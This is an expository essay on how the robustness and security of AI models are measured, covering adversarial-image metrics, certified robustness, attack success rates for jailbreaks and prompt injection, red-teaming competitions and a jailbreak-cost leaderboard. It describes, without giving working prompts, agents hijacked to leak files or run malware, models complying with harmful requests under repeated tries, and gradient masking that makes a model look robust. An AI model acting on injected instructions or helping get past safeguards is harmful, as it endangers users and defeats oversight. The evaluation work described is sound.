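### The Lyapunov exponent

Robust accuracy depends on the skill of whoever designs the attacks. A metric computed from the model alone would avoid that, and Kereopa-Yorke's second metric is an attempt at one. It borrows the Lyapunov exponent, which mathematicians use to identify chaos. Start a system from two almost identical states with a gap δ₀ between them, and let δₜ be the gap after t steps. The exponent is

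λ = (1/t) × log(|δₜ| / |δ₀|)

in the limit of a very small initial gap and a very long time. If λ is positive, small differences grow exponentially. For example, take a number between 0 and 1, double it at every step and drop the whole-number part. The gap doubles each time, so λ is log 2, or about 0.69. Two starting numbers that differ by a millionth will bear no relation to each other after about 20 steps.

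The proposed metric, the Lyapunov Exponent for AI Stability, is

LEAIS(A) = maxᵢ (1/t) × log ||df/dxᵢ||

where f is the system's output and xᵢ is the i-th number in its input. The derivative measures how fast the output changes with that number, and the tester evaluates it at a random point in the input space. A higher value means a less stable system. Kereopa-Yorke argues that the metric may detect weaknesses that distance-based measures miss.

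The formula requires a time t, but an image classifier has none, since it passes the picture through its layers only once. In *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*, Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) count each layer as a time step. But when they added layers to their networks, the total stretching at the boundary between two classes levelled off. Dividing this constant total by more layers gives a lower exponent, so a deeper network looks more stable even though the same small change still flips its answer. In *On Lyapunov exponents and adversarial perturbations*, Prabhu, Desai and Whaley (2018) instead treat an image's pixels, read in order, as a series of measurements over time. Their exponent helped to pick out altered images, but it describes the image, not the classifier.

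LEAIS also depends on arbitrary choices of units. Suppose t is 1 and the derivative is 20, which gives a LEAIS of 3.0. If the developer multiplies all the raw output scores by 10, LEAIS rises by log 10 to 5.3 but, as with the Lipschitz constant, no decision changes. If the developer instead records pixel values from 0 to 255 rather than 0 to 1, LEAIS falls by log 255 to −2.5. The same classifier therefore looks chaotic at 3.0 and stable at −2.5.

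Another problem is that the formula measures the effect of changing one input number at a time, while attackers change them all together. If a score rises by 0.01 for each unit of change in any of the 3,072 numbers, moving one of them by 8/255 raises the score by only 0.0003. Moving all of them by that amount raises it by 0.96, which could easily be enough to change the answer.

Finally, the exponent at a random point is a poor guide to the exponent at the worst point. Storm and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits and mapped its exponents. They were small or negative for typical examples of each digit and much larger near the boundaries between digits, where the network also made more mistakes. One value from a random location would probably have missed the regions with large exponents, and a random point in the space of all possible images is almost certainly meaningless static.

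These defects affect all three proposed uses. A developer could improve the number by changing units, and a regulator could compare two products only if a standard fixed the time, the units and the test inputs. For an operator, LEAIS at a fixed point is as uninformative as complexity, since it changes only when the model does.

### Gradient masking and the CLEVER score

A better metric of the same general kind already existed. CLEVER estimates how far an attacker has to move an input before the classifier's answer can change. As Weng, Zhang and colleagues explain in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), the score for an input x₀ is

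min( g(x₀) / L , R )

where g(x₀) is the lead of the winning class over a rival, L is the fastest rate at which that lead can shrink near x₀, and R is the radius of the region examined. If the lead is 2 and shrinks by at most 10 per unit of distance, no change smaller than 0.2 can reverse it. Multiplying all the scores by 10 multiplies both g and L, so the result stays the same. The tester also starts from a real image and measures the gradient, the direction and rate of steepest change, at many points around it. A statistical method for estimating extremes then gives a value for L.

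This estimate can be badly wrong because of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples even though the examples still exist. Many attacks follow the gradient, so a model with flat or misleading gradients resists them without being any harder to fool in other ways. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree.

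Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple demonstration. Take an undefended network and round every input number up to the nearest 1/255 before the network sees it. The combined function is now a staircase, flat everywhere except at the jumps. Random samples almost never land exactly on a jump, so they all show a gradient of zero, and CLEVER concludes that the answer cannot change. But the rounding has barely altered the images, and an attacker can fool the network about as easily as before. (LEAIS would do no better. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, which is a perfect score.)

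CLEVER's theory assumes that a function has no sudden jumps. The staircase has them, so Goodfellow replaced each one with a very steep ramp, which satisfies the assumption. If the ramps take up a trillionth of each step, 200,000 random samples of a CIFAR-10 image would almost certainly miss every one. Masking can also arise by accident, when a computer rounds a tiny gradient to zero. In either case the tester sees a good score and no warning, because, as Goodfellow pointed out, CLEVER only estimates a bound and doesn't guarantee it.

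Weng and colleagues replied that CLEVER is meant for people who know how their network works. A developer who knows about the rounding step can ignore it when computing gradients, because the rounded image is nearly the same as the original. They tested this on a 121-layer network with 100 photographs. Masking no longer raised the average score against the closest rival class, which was 0.142 without masking, 0.102 when the network first reduced the number of colours, and 0.115 when it first compressed the image as a JPEG.

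The reply works for masking that the tester knows about, which may be enough for a developer checking an honest design. It doesn't help with masking that nobody has noticed, and Weng and colleagues themselves say that CLEVER gives a reasonable score "unless backpropagation fails" (backpropagation is the usual way to compute gradients). A regulator would be worse off, because a company that wanted a good score could hide the masking. Even when everything works, CLEVER is still an estimate.

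Masking still affects published results. One entry on RobustBench added a neural ODE, which treats computation as a process in continuous time, to an existing model. This was meant to make the model stable in Lyapunov's sense, so that small disturbances would die out. The modified model scored 71.28% under AutoAttack. When testers used images altered to fool the original model, the score fell to 64.20%, slightly below the original model's own 66.56%. The added component had evidently made the model harder to attack directly but no more robust.

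### Certified robustness

A certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated distance can change the answer. It gives a lower bound on the smallest alteration that can, which attacks and CLEVER cannot provide. For large networks the best-known method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. The system makes many copies of an image, adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value in each copy, classifies the copies and returns the most common answer.

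Suppose the underlying classifier answers "cat" on at least a fraction p of the noisy copies, and an attacker then moves the image a distance r in some direction. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that, in the worst case, all the answers other than "cat" lie in that direction, beyond a flat boundary at right angles to the move. The noise in any one direction is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must be σ × Φ⁻¹(p) away from the original image for a fraction p of the copies to fall short of it. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the number of standard deviations below which a fraction p of a normal distribution lies.

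After the attacker's move, the boundary is only σ × Φ⁻¹(p) − r away. While that distance is positive, more than half of the noisy copies still fall on the "cat" side, and "cat" remains the most common answer. The certified radius is therefore

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326 and R is about 1.16. With p = 0.9 it would be 0.64.

The tester has to estimate p from a sample. If the model labels all of 690 noisy copies "cat", the tester can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.99. The radius grows only slowly with sample size. Even if 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius at the same confidence is only about 1.9.

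The certificate covers every attack within its radius, including attacks not yet invented. This would suit a regulator, because a new attack could not overturn a product's earlier result. But each certificate applies to only one image, and it guarantees a stable answer, which may be wrong. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the same procedure to certify regions around adversarial examples, where the smoothed classifier is reliably wrong.

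The standard form of smoothing also certifies only L2 distances, as *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) explains. If every number in a CIFAR-10 image changes by the same amount, an L2 distance of 1.16 allows each to change by only about 5/255, less than the benchmark's 8/255. Larger images are much harder to certify, because a typical ImageNet photograph has 150,528 numbers and an L2 radius of 0.5 covers a uniform change of about a third of one colour step.

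Cohen and colleagues reported their main ImageNet result, a certified accuracy of 49%, at that radius of 0.5. More noise gives larger radii but hides more of the image. In their experiments, raising σ from 0.25 to 1.0 reduced accuracy on unaltered images from 67% to 44%. Each prediction also requires running the classifier many times, which may be too slow for a system that has to react quickly. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues raised the certified accuracy from 49% to 71% by using an image-generating model to remove the noise before classification.

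Certification still lags well behind attack-based testing at the usual benchmark distance of 8/255. In April 2026, the entry with a provable guarantee on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list was a five-layer network from 2020. Its proof covers 32.24% of test images, and the network classifies fewer than half of all test images correctly even without an attack. RobustBench concentrates on defences tested by attack, so its list probably omits certified models that perform better. Even so, a legal minimum based on proof at this distance would currently exclude the models that do best under attack.

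### Distances between texts

For images, a distance limit is a rough stand-in for "a person wouldn't notice", but text has no good equivalent. The number of characters or words an attacker changes is a poor measure, because changing one digit in an account number can send a payment to a thief, while rewording an entire email can leave its meaning intact. Another option is to have a language model convert each text into a list of numbers and measure the distance between the lists. That distance would depend on the model used, and an attacker might be able to fool that model too.

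Some certificates do exist for text. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues proposed erase-and-check, a defence against attackers who add a string of words to the end of a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. The system runs the filter on the full text and on versions with the last word removed, the last two removed, and so on up to a limit. One of these versions is the original request, provided the added string is within the limit. If the filter recognises that request as harmful, the system is certain to block the longer text too. The guarantee is narrow, because the system must check far more versions if the attacker can scatter the extra words anywhere. Five words can be removed from a text of 100 in about 75 million ways.

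Neither kind of limit fits the company's email agent, because a hostile email has no harmless original to measure its distance from. Unlike an image classifier, the agent works in a natural sequence of steps, where what it reads and does at one step affects the next, so the t in Lyapunov's formula would make sense. But there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two emails, or between sending a file to a colleague and sending it to a stranger.

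The legal idea of robustness for such systems doesn't involve distance either. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) reads the EU's AI Act as requiring a high-risk system to keep working as intended when users or third parties try to get around its safeguards. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) finds the Act's definition of robustness too vague, but adding the 8/255 limit from image research would not make it more useful for an agent that reads email. Testers of language models mostly ignore distance and count how many of their attacks succeed.

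## Attack success rate

If testers send the company's email agent 500 hostile messages and it leaks a file after ten of them, its attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. That figure means little until the testers also say what they decided on five points:

- the goals, such as leaking a file or sending a payment
- the attacks allowed, which can be a fixed list of old ones or anything a skilled person can invent
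- the number of tries at each goal
- the system's settings, including the model version, its instructions, its tools and any filters around it
- the judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attempt succeeded

A change of settings can greatly change the attack success rate. For the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI company Reflection planted the same message in material that agents were reading and counted how often each agent carried out the attacker's instructions. An agent running on the model Inkling 1T did so in 43.4% of 949 episodes. The rate fell to 1.1% after Reflection added a short policy to the agent's instructions telling it to treat such material as data and not as a source of orders.

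The choice of attacks can affect the result as much. Reflection also tested whether agents would carry out harmful requests from their own users. Inkling never took the harmful step when it had to continue a prewritten script. When another model played the user and adapted its requests for up to 15 turns, Inkling complied in 37.0% of cases, though some of that gap may come from differences between the scenarios.

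A low rate can also mean that the agent doesn't work. In one of Reflection's tests, Nemotron 3 Ultra had an ASR of 4.6%, but it completed only 21.7% of its ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking it. An agent that did nothing would score 0%, so Reflection reports each ASR alongside the share of ordinary tasks completed.

### The probability behind the rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model, much as a poll of 1,000 voters estimates how a country will vote. The threat model consists of an exact definition of success, a distribution of the goals attackers might pursue, and the conditions they work under, such as what they know about the system and how many tries they get.

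Two ASRs can support a claim that one system is safer than another if the underlying probabilities are comparable, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence, and each ASR is a valid measurement of its own probability. They liken a lack of conceptual coherence to a drug trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Enrolling more patients would make both figures more precise, but they still wouldn't show which treatment is better.

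In jailbreak research, the first condition often fails because many published ASRs are fractions of goals reached rather than fractions of attacks that succeeded. A goal counts as reached if any one of several tries succeeds, so a researcher can raise the ASR by making more tries per goal.

### Repeated tries

If every try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

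1 − (1 − p)^k

With p at 1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 tries is about 63%. But a system can also have a 1% single-try rate because one harmful request in a hundred always succeeds and the other 99 never do. The average over all requests then stays at 1% however often the attacker repeats each one. In an intermediate case, a tenth of the requests succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do. The single-try rate is again 1%, but the average rises to about 10% after 100 tries.

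If repeated tries at the same request are independent, the many-try rate lies between the two extremes, here 1% and 63%. Testers can't tell from the single-try rate where in that range the many-try rate falls, so they have to try each request many times.

Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 100 harmful requests and two versions of Llama 2, a model from 2023. They collected 49 replies to each request under each of 49 combinations of decoding settings, which control how a model picks each word. When they counted one reply per request, the ASR was about 20% under nearly all the settings. When they counted a request as successful if any of the 49 replies was harmful, the ASR rose with the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random. A higher temperature reduced the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from practically zero to slightly above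 zero, which is often enough to produce at least one harmful reply in 49 tries.

In 2023, Yangsibo Huang and colleagues reported an attack success rate of 89% for their own method, which varies the decoding settings, and 31% for an established rival. They generated 392 replies to each request with their own method and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one, but they generated only one reply with the rival. If each reply had only a 1% chance of being harmful, 392 replies would include at least one harmful reply 98% of the time. Their method may still be better, but this comparison doesn't establish that.

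Repeating a plain request is a strong attack. Junjie Chu and colleagues compared 17 jailbreak methods, allowing each about 50 tries per request. The best method reached an 88% success rate against the smaller Llama 2 model, while most of the others stayed below 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same model the requests without a jailbreak, 50 times each at a high temperature, and reached 83%. The two figures are not strictly comparable because the studies used different judges.

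Some developers now publish figures for both single and repeated tries. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 does so for two prompt injection tests. In one, testers replayed attacks from a public competition, and in the other, an automated attacker made 200 tries at each of 40 coding scenarios. VentureBeat reports similar figures for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a test where the agent operated a graphical interface. The fourth column below applies the formula to the single-try rate, as if all tries were independent and equally likely to succeed.

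| Model and test | One try | Number of tries | Expected from the formula | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, replayed attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, replayed attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | over 99.9% | 78.6% |

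The observed figure is lower every time, so the successes must cluster in certain scenarios. About one in 14 coding attempts against Opus 4.8 succeeded, yet all 200 attempts failed in 17 of the 40 scenarios. Applying the formula to the single-attempt rate would therefore have overstated the risk from a persistent attacker. Treating the 0.56% for Opus 5 as that risk would greatly understate it, since a persistent attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios.

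Whether a safeguard appears to help can depend on whether attempts or scenarios are counted. Anthropic added a detector of injected instructions to Claude Mythos 5 and ran the coding test again. The share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of broken scenarios rose from 8 to 11. Both differences may be due to chance, but a developer would have recorded a small gain if its release gate used attempts and a loss if it used scenarios.

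Real attackers learn from failures, so their tries aren't independent, and the many-try rate can rise above what the formula predicts. Each further attempt also makes discovery more likely, as Anthropic points out. Many attacks unfold over a conversation, where each message builds on the last. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested models from several companies with single messages and with whole conversations, and the two tests ranked the models differently.

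### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Chouldechova and colleagues' second condition, valid measurement, can fail even when everyone has agreed on the threat model. One cause is a poor choice of test requests. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests that were supposed to violate the usage policies of large AI companies. Without any jailbreak, models complied with between 31% and 52% of them, and with more than 80% in some categories. These rates are less alarming given that the requests include asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activities against OpenAI's policy at the time and found that complying would clearly break the policy in one case, arguably in seven and clearly not in two.

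Judges make mistakes as well. In large tests the judge is usually another language model, because people can't read hundreds of thousands of replies. Suppose the true success probability is p, the judge recognises a fraction h of the real successes, and it wrongly counts a fraction f of the failures as successes. The average ASR it reports is

h × p + f × (1 − p)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks on each of two systems succeed half the time. The judge classifies about 80% of the replies from each system correctly, but its errors differ. On the first system, it might recognise 76% of the successful attacks and count 16% of the failed ones as successes, which gives a reported ASR of 46%. On the second, it might recognise 90% and miscount 30%, which gives 60%. The second system then looks considerably less secure, even though attacks succeed equally often on both.

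Judge errors distort the ASR more when attacks rarely succeed. If attackers succeed 0.5% of the time, and the judge recognises 90% of successes (h) but counts 2% of failures as successes (f), the reported ASR is 2.4%, nearly five times the true rate, and most of the reported successes are errors. Testers who know h and f can correct for this by subtracting f from the reported rate and dividing by h − f. They have to estimate both separately for each system by having people check a sample of the replies. Chouldechova and colleagues found that jailbreak researchers rarely do this.

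Changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models in a 2024 study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues. With a rule-based judge, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the replies, the rate was 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet.

An attack's success is easier to judge when the goal is an action. For example, a short program can check whether an email agent has sent a file to an outside address. This is one reason to trust ASRs for prompt injection somewhat more than ASRs for jailbreaks, where someone has to decide how helpful a harmful answer was.

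### New attacks on old tests

An ASR can also go out of date while the system stays the same. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the NIST group now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes tests of agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That model was then among the best at resisting known attacks. The strongest attack already in AgentDojo, a public set of tests from ETH Zurich, succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks for this model, using some of AgentDojo's simulated office tasks and keeping others back for the test. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

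The new attacks also worked in AgentDojo's simulations of banking, travel booking and workplace chat, which the attackers had not used to develop them. A company that had approved the model because of the 11% figure would have been relying on the attackers making little effort.

CAISI also measured ASR separately for five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to a stranger to stealing the user's largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. The average was 57%, but the agent was much easier to hijack for some goals than for others. Attackers could often get it to download and run a malicious program, which could give them control of the user's computer. Large-scale data theft worked less often. An average over such goals gives each one equal weight, regardless of how much harm it would cause.

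When CAISI tried each attack 25 times, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every try had a 57% chance of success whatever the goal, 25 tries would almost certainly have produced at least one success, so the attacks must have failed almost every time for at least one goal.

Public competitions can bring in many more attackers than a government team has staff. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one that offered $40,000 in prizes. Over three weeks, 464 people made 271,588 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and gave the user no sign of it. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the agent's reply.

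Participants succeeded 8,648 times and broke every model at least once. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest ASR, at 0.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 8.5%. Participants broke Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. More capable models were not reliably more resistant, as CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* also points out. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on a difficult science test, but their ASRs were 8.5% and 4.8% respectively.

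The success rate reported from such an event depends heavily on the denominator. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the attacks submitted for judging, because participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit. An even larger competition in 2025 produced a wider range of figures. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports more than 60,000 successes in 1.8 million attacks on agents running on 22 models, and Gray Swan, the company behind both competitions, gives ASRs from 1.47% to 6.49% for individual models. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the same competition, one of the organisers describes the result both as one violation in every 25 chats and as a 100% success rate, because every agent eventually failed.

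Dziemian and colleagues later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. The attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. Those that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus 4.5. A benchmark built only from attacks on weak models would therefore make strong models look more secure than they are.

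Dziemian and colleagues warn against reading the ASRs as measures of security in real deployments, partly because participants chose which models and scenarios to attack. They also call the rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-message attacks, since participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. Few real attackers know that much. But "upper bound" is too strong, because more skilful attackers might have done better and the rates leave out many hijackings that the user would have noticed only after the damage was done.

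### When no attack succeeds

Testers of a good system may see no successful attacks, but they can still calculate how high the true success rate might be. If each of n independent trials succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is (1 − p)^n. That chance is 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. A higher rate would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95% upper confidence bound.

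If the email agent withstands 300 hostile messages, the company can say with 95% confidence that its attack success rate is below 1%. To say the rate is below 0.1% with the same confidence, it needs 3,000 messages without a failure. Comparing two agents takes even more trials. Testers need about 2,300 trials of each agent for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 2%.

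The bound applies only to the kind of attack that the testers sampled. In Reflection's main test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had no failures in 949 episodes, which would put its failure rate below about 0.3%. But every episode used the same planted message, and the episodes reused 97 user tasks, so the result is closer to a test of one attack in 949 situations than a test of 949 attacks. Reflection says that its 0.00% does not mean a zero failure rate against other attacks. Similarly, Anthropic saw no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios with its strongest safeguards on, so the rule allows for a true rate of up to 2.3% of such scenarios, with ten tries at each.

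The rule would give an attack success rate below 0.05% for the 6,000 failed emails to Irarrázaval's agent. But those emails were not independent trials, because earlier emails made the agent more likely to treat later ones as attacks. The senders were also volunteers, many with no particular skill in attacking AI.

The same caution applies to rates above zero. Dziemian and colleagues report an ASR of 4.82% for agents with ordinary software tools, with a 95% interval from 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval this narrow would be reasonable if the attempts were independent, but a few skilled participants contributed a large share of the successes, often by reusing one template. A single template worked with minor changes in 21 scenarios. Without those few participants, the ASR could easily have fallen outside the interval.

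### Herley's argument

In 2016 Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in a paper called *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that no amount of testing can show a system to be secure. One successful break-in proves that a system is insecure, but a system that has withstood every attack so far might still be vulnerable to one that nobody has tried.

Herley also concluded that lists of security requirements only grow, because new attacks can give people reasons to add safeguards but no observation can give them a reason to remove one. To refute an expert's claim that a system needs a certain safeguard to be secure, someone would have to find a system that is secure without it. Nobody can observe that a system is secure, since even one that has gone ten years without a break-in may only have been lucky.

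A pass mark for ASR has the same weakness if people treat it as a condition for security, because evidence can lower the limit but never raise it. For example, a regulator might require an email agent to have an ASR below 1% to count as secure. If an agent that scored 0.5% is hijacked, the regulator can conclude that the limit should be lower. If an agent that scored 3% runs for years without trouble, supporters of the limit can say that no serious attacker has tried. When an agent fails the test, by contrast, the result is definite, because someone has actually made it leak a file.

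The best reply is to replace claims that systems are secure with narrower claims that observation can refute. For example, 30 successes in 300 trials would refute the claim that "attackers like these, with up to 15 tries, succeed less than 1% of the time." Claims that a safeguard is necessary can become claims about how much it reduces the attack success rate, which people can test by removing it. Schneier makes a similar distinction when he writes that preventing prompt injection is impossible in the general case, but that "we are getting much better at blocking it in specific cases." Scientists can't prove a general law by observation either, but they trust one more after it has survived tests that would probably have exposed a mistake.

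By that standard, how much a passing score shows depends on how capable the attackers were. Testers can check this by having the same attackers target a system with known weaknesses. Anthropic's coding test includes a rough version of this check. Its automated attacker broke 23 of the 40 scenarios against Opus 4.8, so it was clearly capable of succeeding, and it broke 13 against Opus 5. But Anthropic had tuned the attacker on earlier models, so some of the apparent improvement may come from attacks that did not suit Opus 5, much as the old attacks in AgentDojo did not suit Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

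The reply makes ASRs usable but only partly answers Herley. The narrow claim is about attackers like those in the test, while the company wants to know about the ones it will face, and nobody can randomly sample future attackers. Someone has to assume that the two groups are similar enough, and a good score can't confirm that assumption.

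## The cost of a successful attack

A company that can't predict who will attack its email agent may still be able to estimate what an attacker would gain. Suppose someone could steal $5,000 by getting the agent to change a supplier's payment details. If each hostile email costs one cent to send and 2% of them work, the first success costs 50 cents on average, so the attack is well worth trying. To raise the average above $5,000, the company would have to cut the success rate below one in 500,000, and it would need about 1.5 million failed attacks in a row to show that it had. It could also make each try more expensive. If attackers first had to pose as a verified supplier, at $100 a try, a 2% success rate would bring the average to $5,000.

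A minimum cost can be justified by the principle that an attack should cost more than it brings in. Security engineers have long thought this way. In *Attacking smartcards*, Poll tells students that no smartcard is completely secure, and that the crucial question is whether the attacker's effort exceeds the possible gain. Cryptographers call the computation needed to break a system its work factor. For a cipher with a 128-bit key, trying every key would take about 3 × 10^38 attempts.

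Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, want a similar measure for language models. They imagine asking two models for a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. If ten attempts are allowed, both have an attack success rate of 100%, although the second took ten times as much effort to break. A cost figure shows this difference and, as long as the attack eventually succeeds, doesn't depend on how many attempts the tester allowed.

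Comparing the cost of an attack with the attacker's gains works best for theft. Someone who wants to build a chemical weapon isn't seeking a profit, so a regulator would have to compare the cost with what such people can afford, which is much harder to estimate.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

In July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, launched a public ranking of AI models by how much it costs to jailbreak them. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains (chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives and cyberattacks). They collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them in 1,500 ways, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 by an experienced tester. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in a domain.

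| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the expert | Cost per jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above about $14,200 |

The $58 is simply what the random search against Grok 4.5 cost, about $3,700, divided by the 63 jailbreaks it turned up. But an attacker needs only one, so Timm and colleagues also estimated the cost of finding the first. In simplified form, the estimate is

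cost = c × m × N × r

- c is the average price of one query to the model.
- m is the average number of queries per combination. The attacker tries each combination on 8 requests and drops it if it works on fewer than 4. Otherwise the attacker continues to 103 requests, enough to tell a combination that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.
- N is the average number of combinations the attacker goes through before one passes.
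- r corrects for near-duplicates. Ten variations on one idea are harder to come across than ten separate ideas, so they raise the estimate.

If a query costs 10 cents, a tenth of the combinations survive the first 8 requests, and one in 50 finally passes, then m is 17.5 and N is 50. Without duplicates, the first jailbreak costs about $88.

The estimated cost depends heavily on the assumed attacker. For cyberattacks with Grok 4.5, the simple average is $24, according to FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). The formula gives $206, or $954 if the attacker skips the quick check and tests every combination on all 103 requests. Timm and colleagues label anything below $500 weak and anything from $500 to $5,000 moderate, so the same model could be rated either way. The models' ranking stayed the same under every setting they tried, which makes the method more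 useful for comparing models than for enforcing a dollar limit.

The announcement's "more than a hundredfold" gap between models also mixes two calculations, since the $58 is a simple average and the $14,200 comes from the formula. If the formula is used for all the models, the lower bound on the cost of breaking the two strongest is about 70 to 140 times the cost of breaking Grok 4.5 in four of the domains. The formula shows no gap in biology, because the random search found no jailbreak for any of the three models.

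### When the search finds nothing

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, N would be infinite because no combination passed. Timm and colleagues instead use 3/n as an upper bound on the success rate when no test succeeds. For 1,000 random combinations, that bound is 3 in 1,000, so an attacker would probably need at least 333 tries on average, which is the basis for the $14,200 figure.

An attacker could succeed for less than this. If exactly 3 in 1,000 combinations worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within the first 100 tries, for less than a third of the price. The bound also covers only random combinations of these 67 techniques. FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which Timm and colleagues consider particularly effective against the best-defended models.

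The bound depends as much on the amount of testing as on the models. Twelve of the 20 model-domain pairs have the same bound of $14,200, including biology for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, because the random search found nothing in any of them. If FAR.AI had tried 10,000 random combinations and still found nothing, the formula would have given a bound roughly ten times as high for the same models.

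Mistakes by the automated judge may have contributed to the empty results in biology. People who checked a sample of replies found that the judge had missed 20 of 60 real successes in that domain. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biological request would score about 67% on average, below the 75% bar. The judge's mistakes can't be the whole explanation, because they are probably not spread evenly across jailbreaks and the companies guard biology more closely than most other subjects. Timm and colleagues think the mistakes don't affect the comparison between models.

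Other omissions make the figures too low. The figures include only the charges for using the models and assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. Someone starting from nothing would need time to build one. The tests also used direct chat, not agents, so they are little help in estimating the cost of hijacking the company's email agent with a prompt injection.

### The Minimal Standard for Safeguards

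The Minimal Standard for Safeguards, which FAR.AI published with the leaderboard, does not include a price. Under the standard, developers should use reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards so that no jailbreak from FAR.AI's collection, and no easily found combination of them, reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. In the tests, "reliably" meant the same 75%. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro do not meet the standard.

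The level is based on what competitors already do. Several companies have publicly described the defences they run in their products against these attacks, such as filters on requests and replies and monitors that read a model's reasoning. A company that fails therefore can't easily argue that the standard is unattainable. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't show a model to be secure, which avoids the mistake that Herley described.

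A standard based on competitors' practice would be low if all the competitors were careless, and it contains no estimate of how much protection is enough. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how much stronger they should become as models grow more capable.

A minimum standard shared by all developers may do more good than a very high standard at one company. An attacker who fails with one model can try another, so the public's protection depends on the lowest cost of attack among models of similar ability. Doubling the cost of breaking Claude Fable 5 would do little to stop someone who can get the same help from Grok 4.5 for $100.

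### Expert hours

Skilled work is often the largest part of an attack's cost, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures it directly. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the earlier model and more than 7 hours in the later one. At $200 an hour, the expert's time would cost about $33 for the earlier model and more than $1,400 for the later one. By the time the report was published, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system it had tested.

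*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about AISI's work, gives other examples. One model took about 5 hours to jailbreak for requests about biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes for requests about other kinds of harm. Across the latest models from different companies, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours.

Davies rightly calls the time to a jailbreak "a pretty rough metric". The 10-minute attack used a weakness that was already public, so the figure leaves out the time someone else spent discovering it. Another expert might have needed half or twice as long for the 7-hour attack. Testers also improve with practice, and if AISI's team got better during those six months, the 40-fold difference understates how much the safeguards improved.

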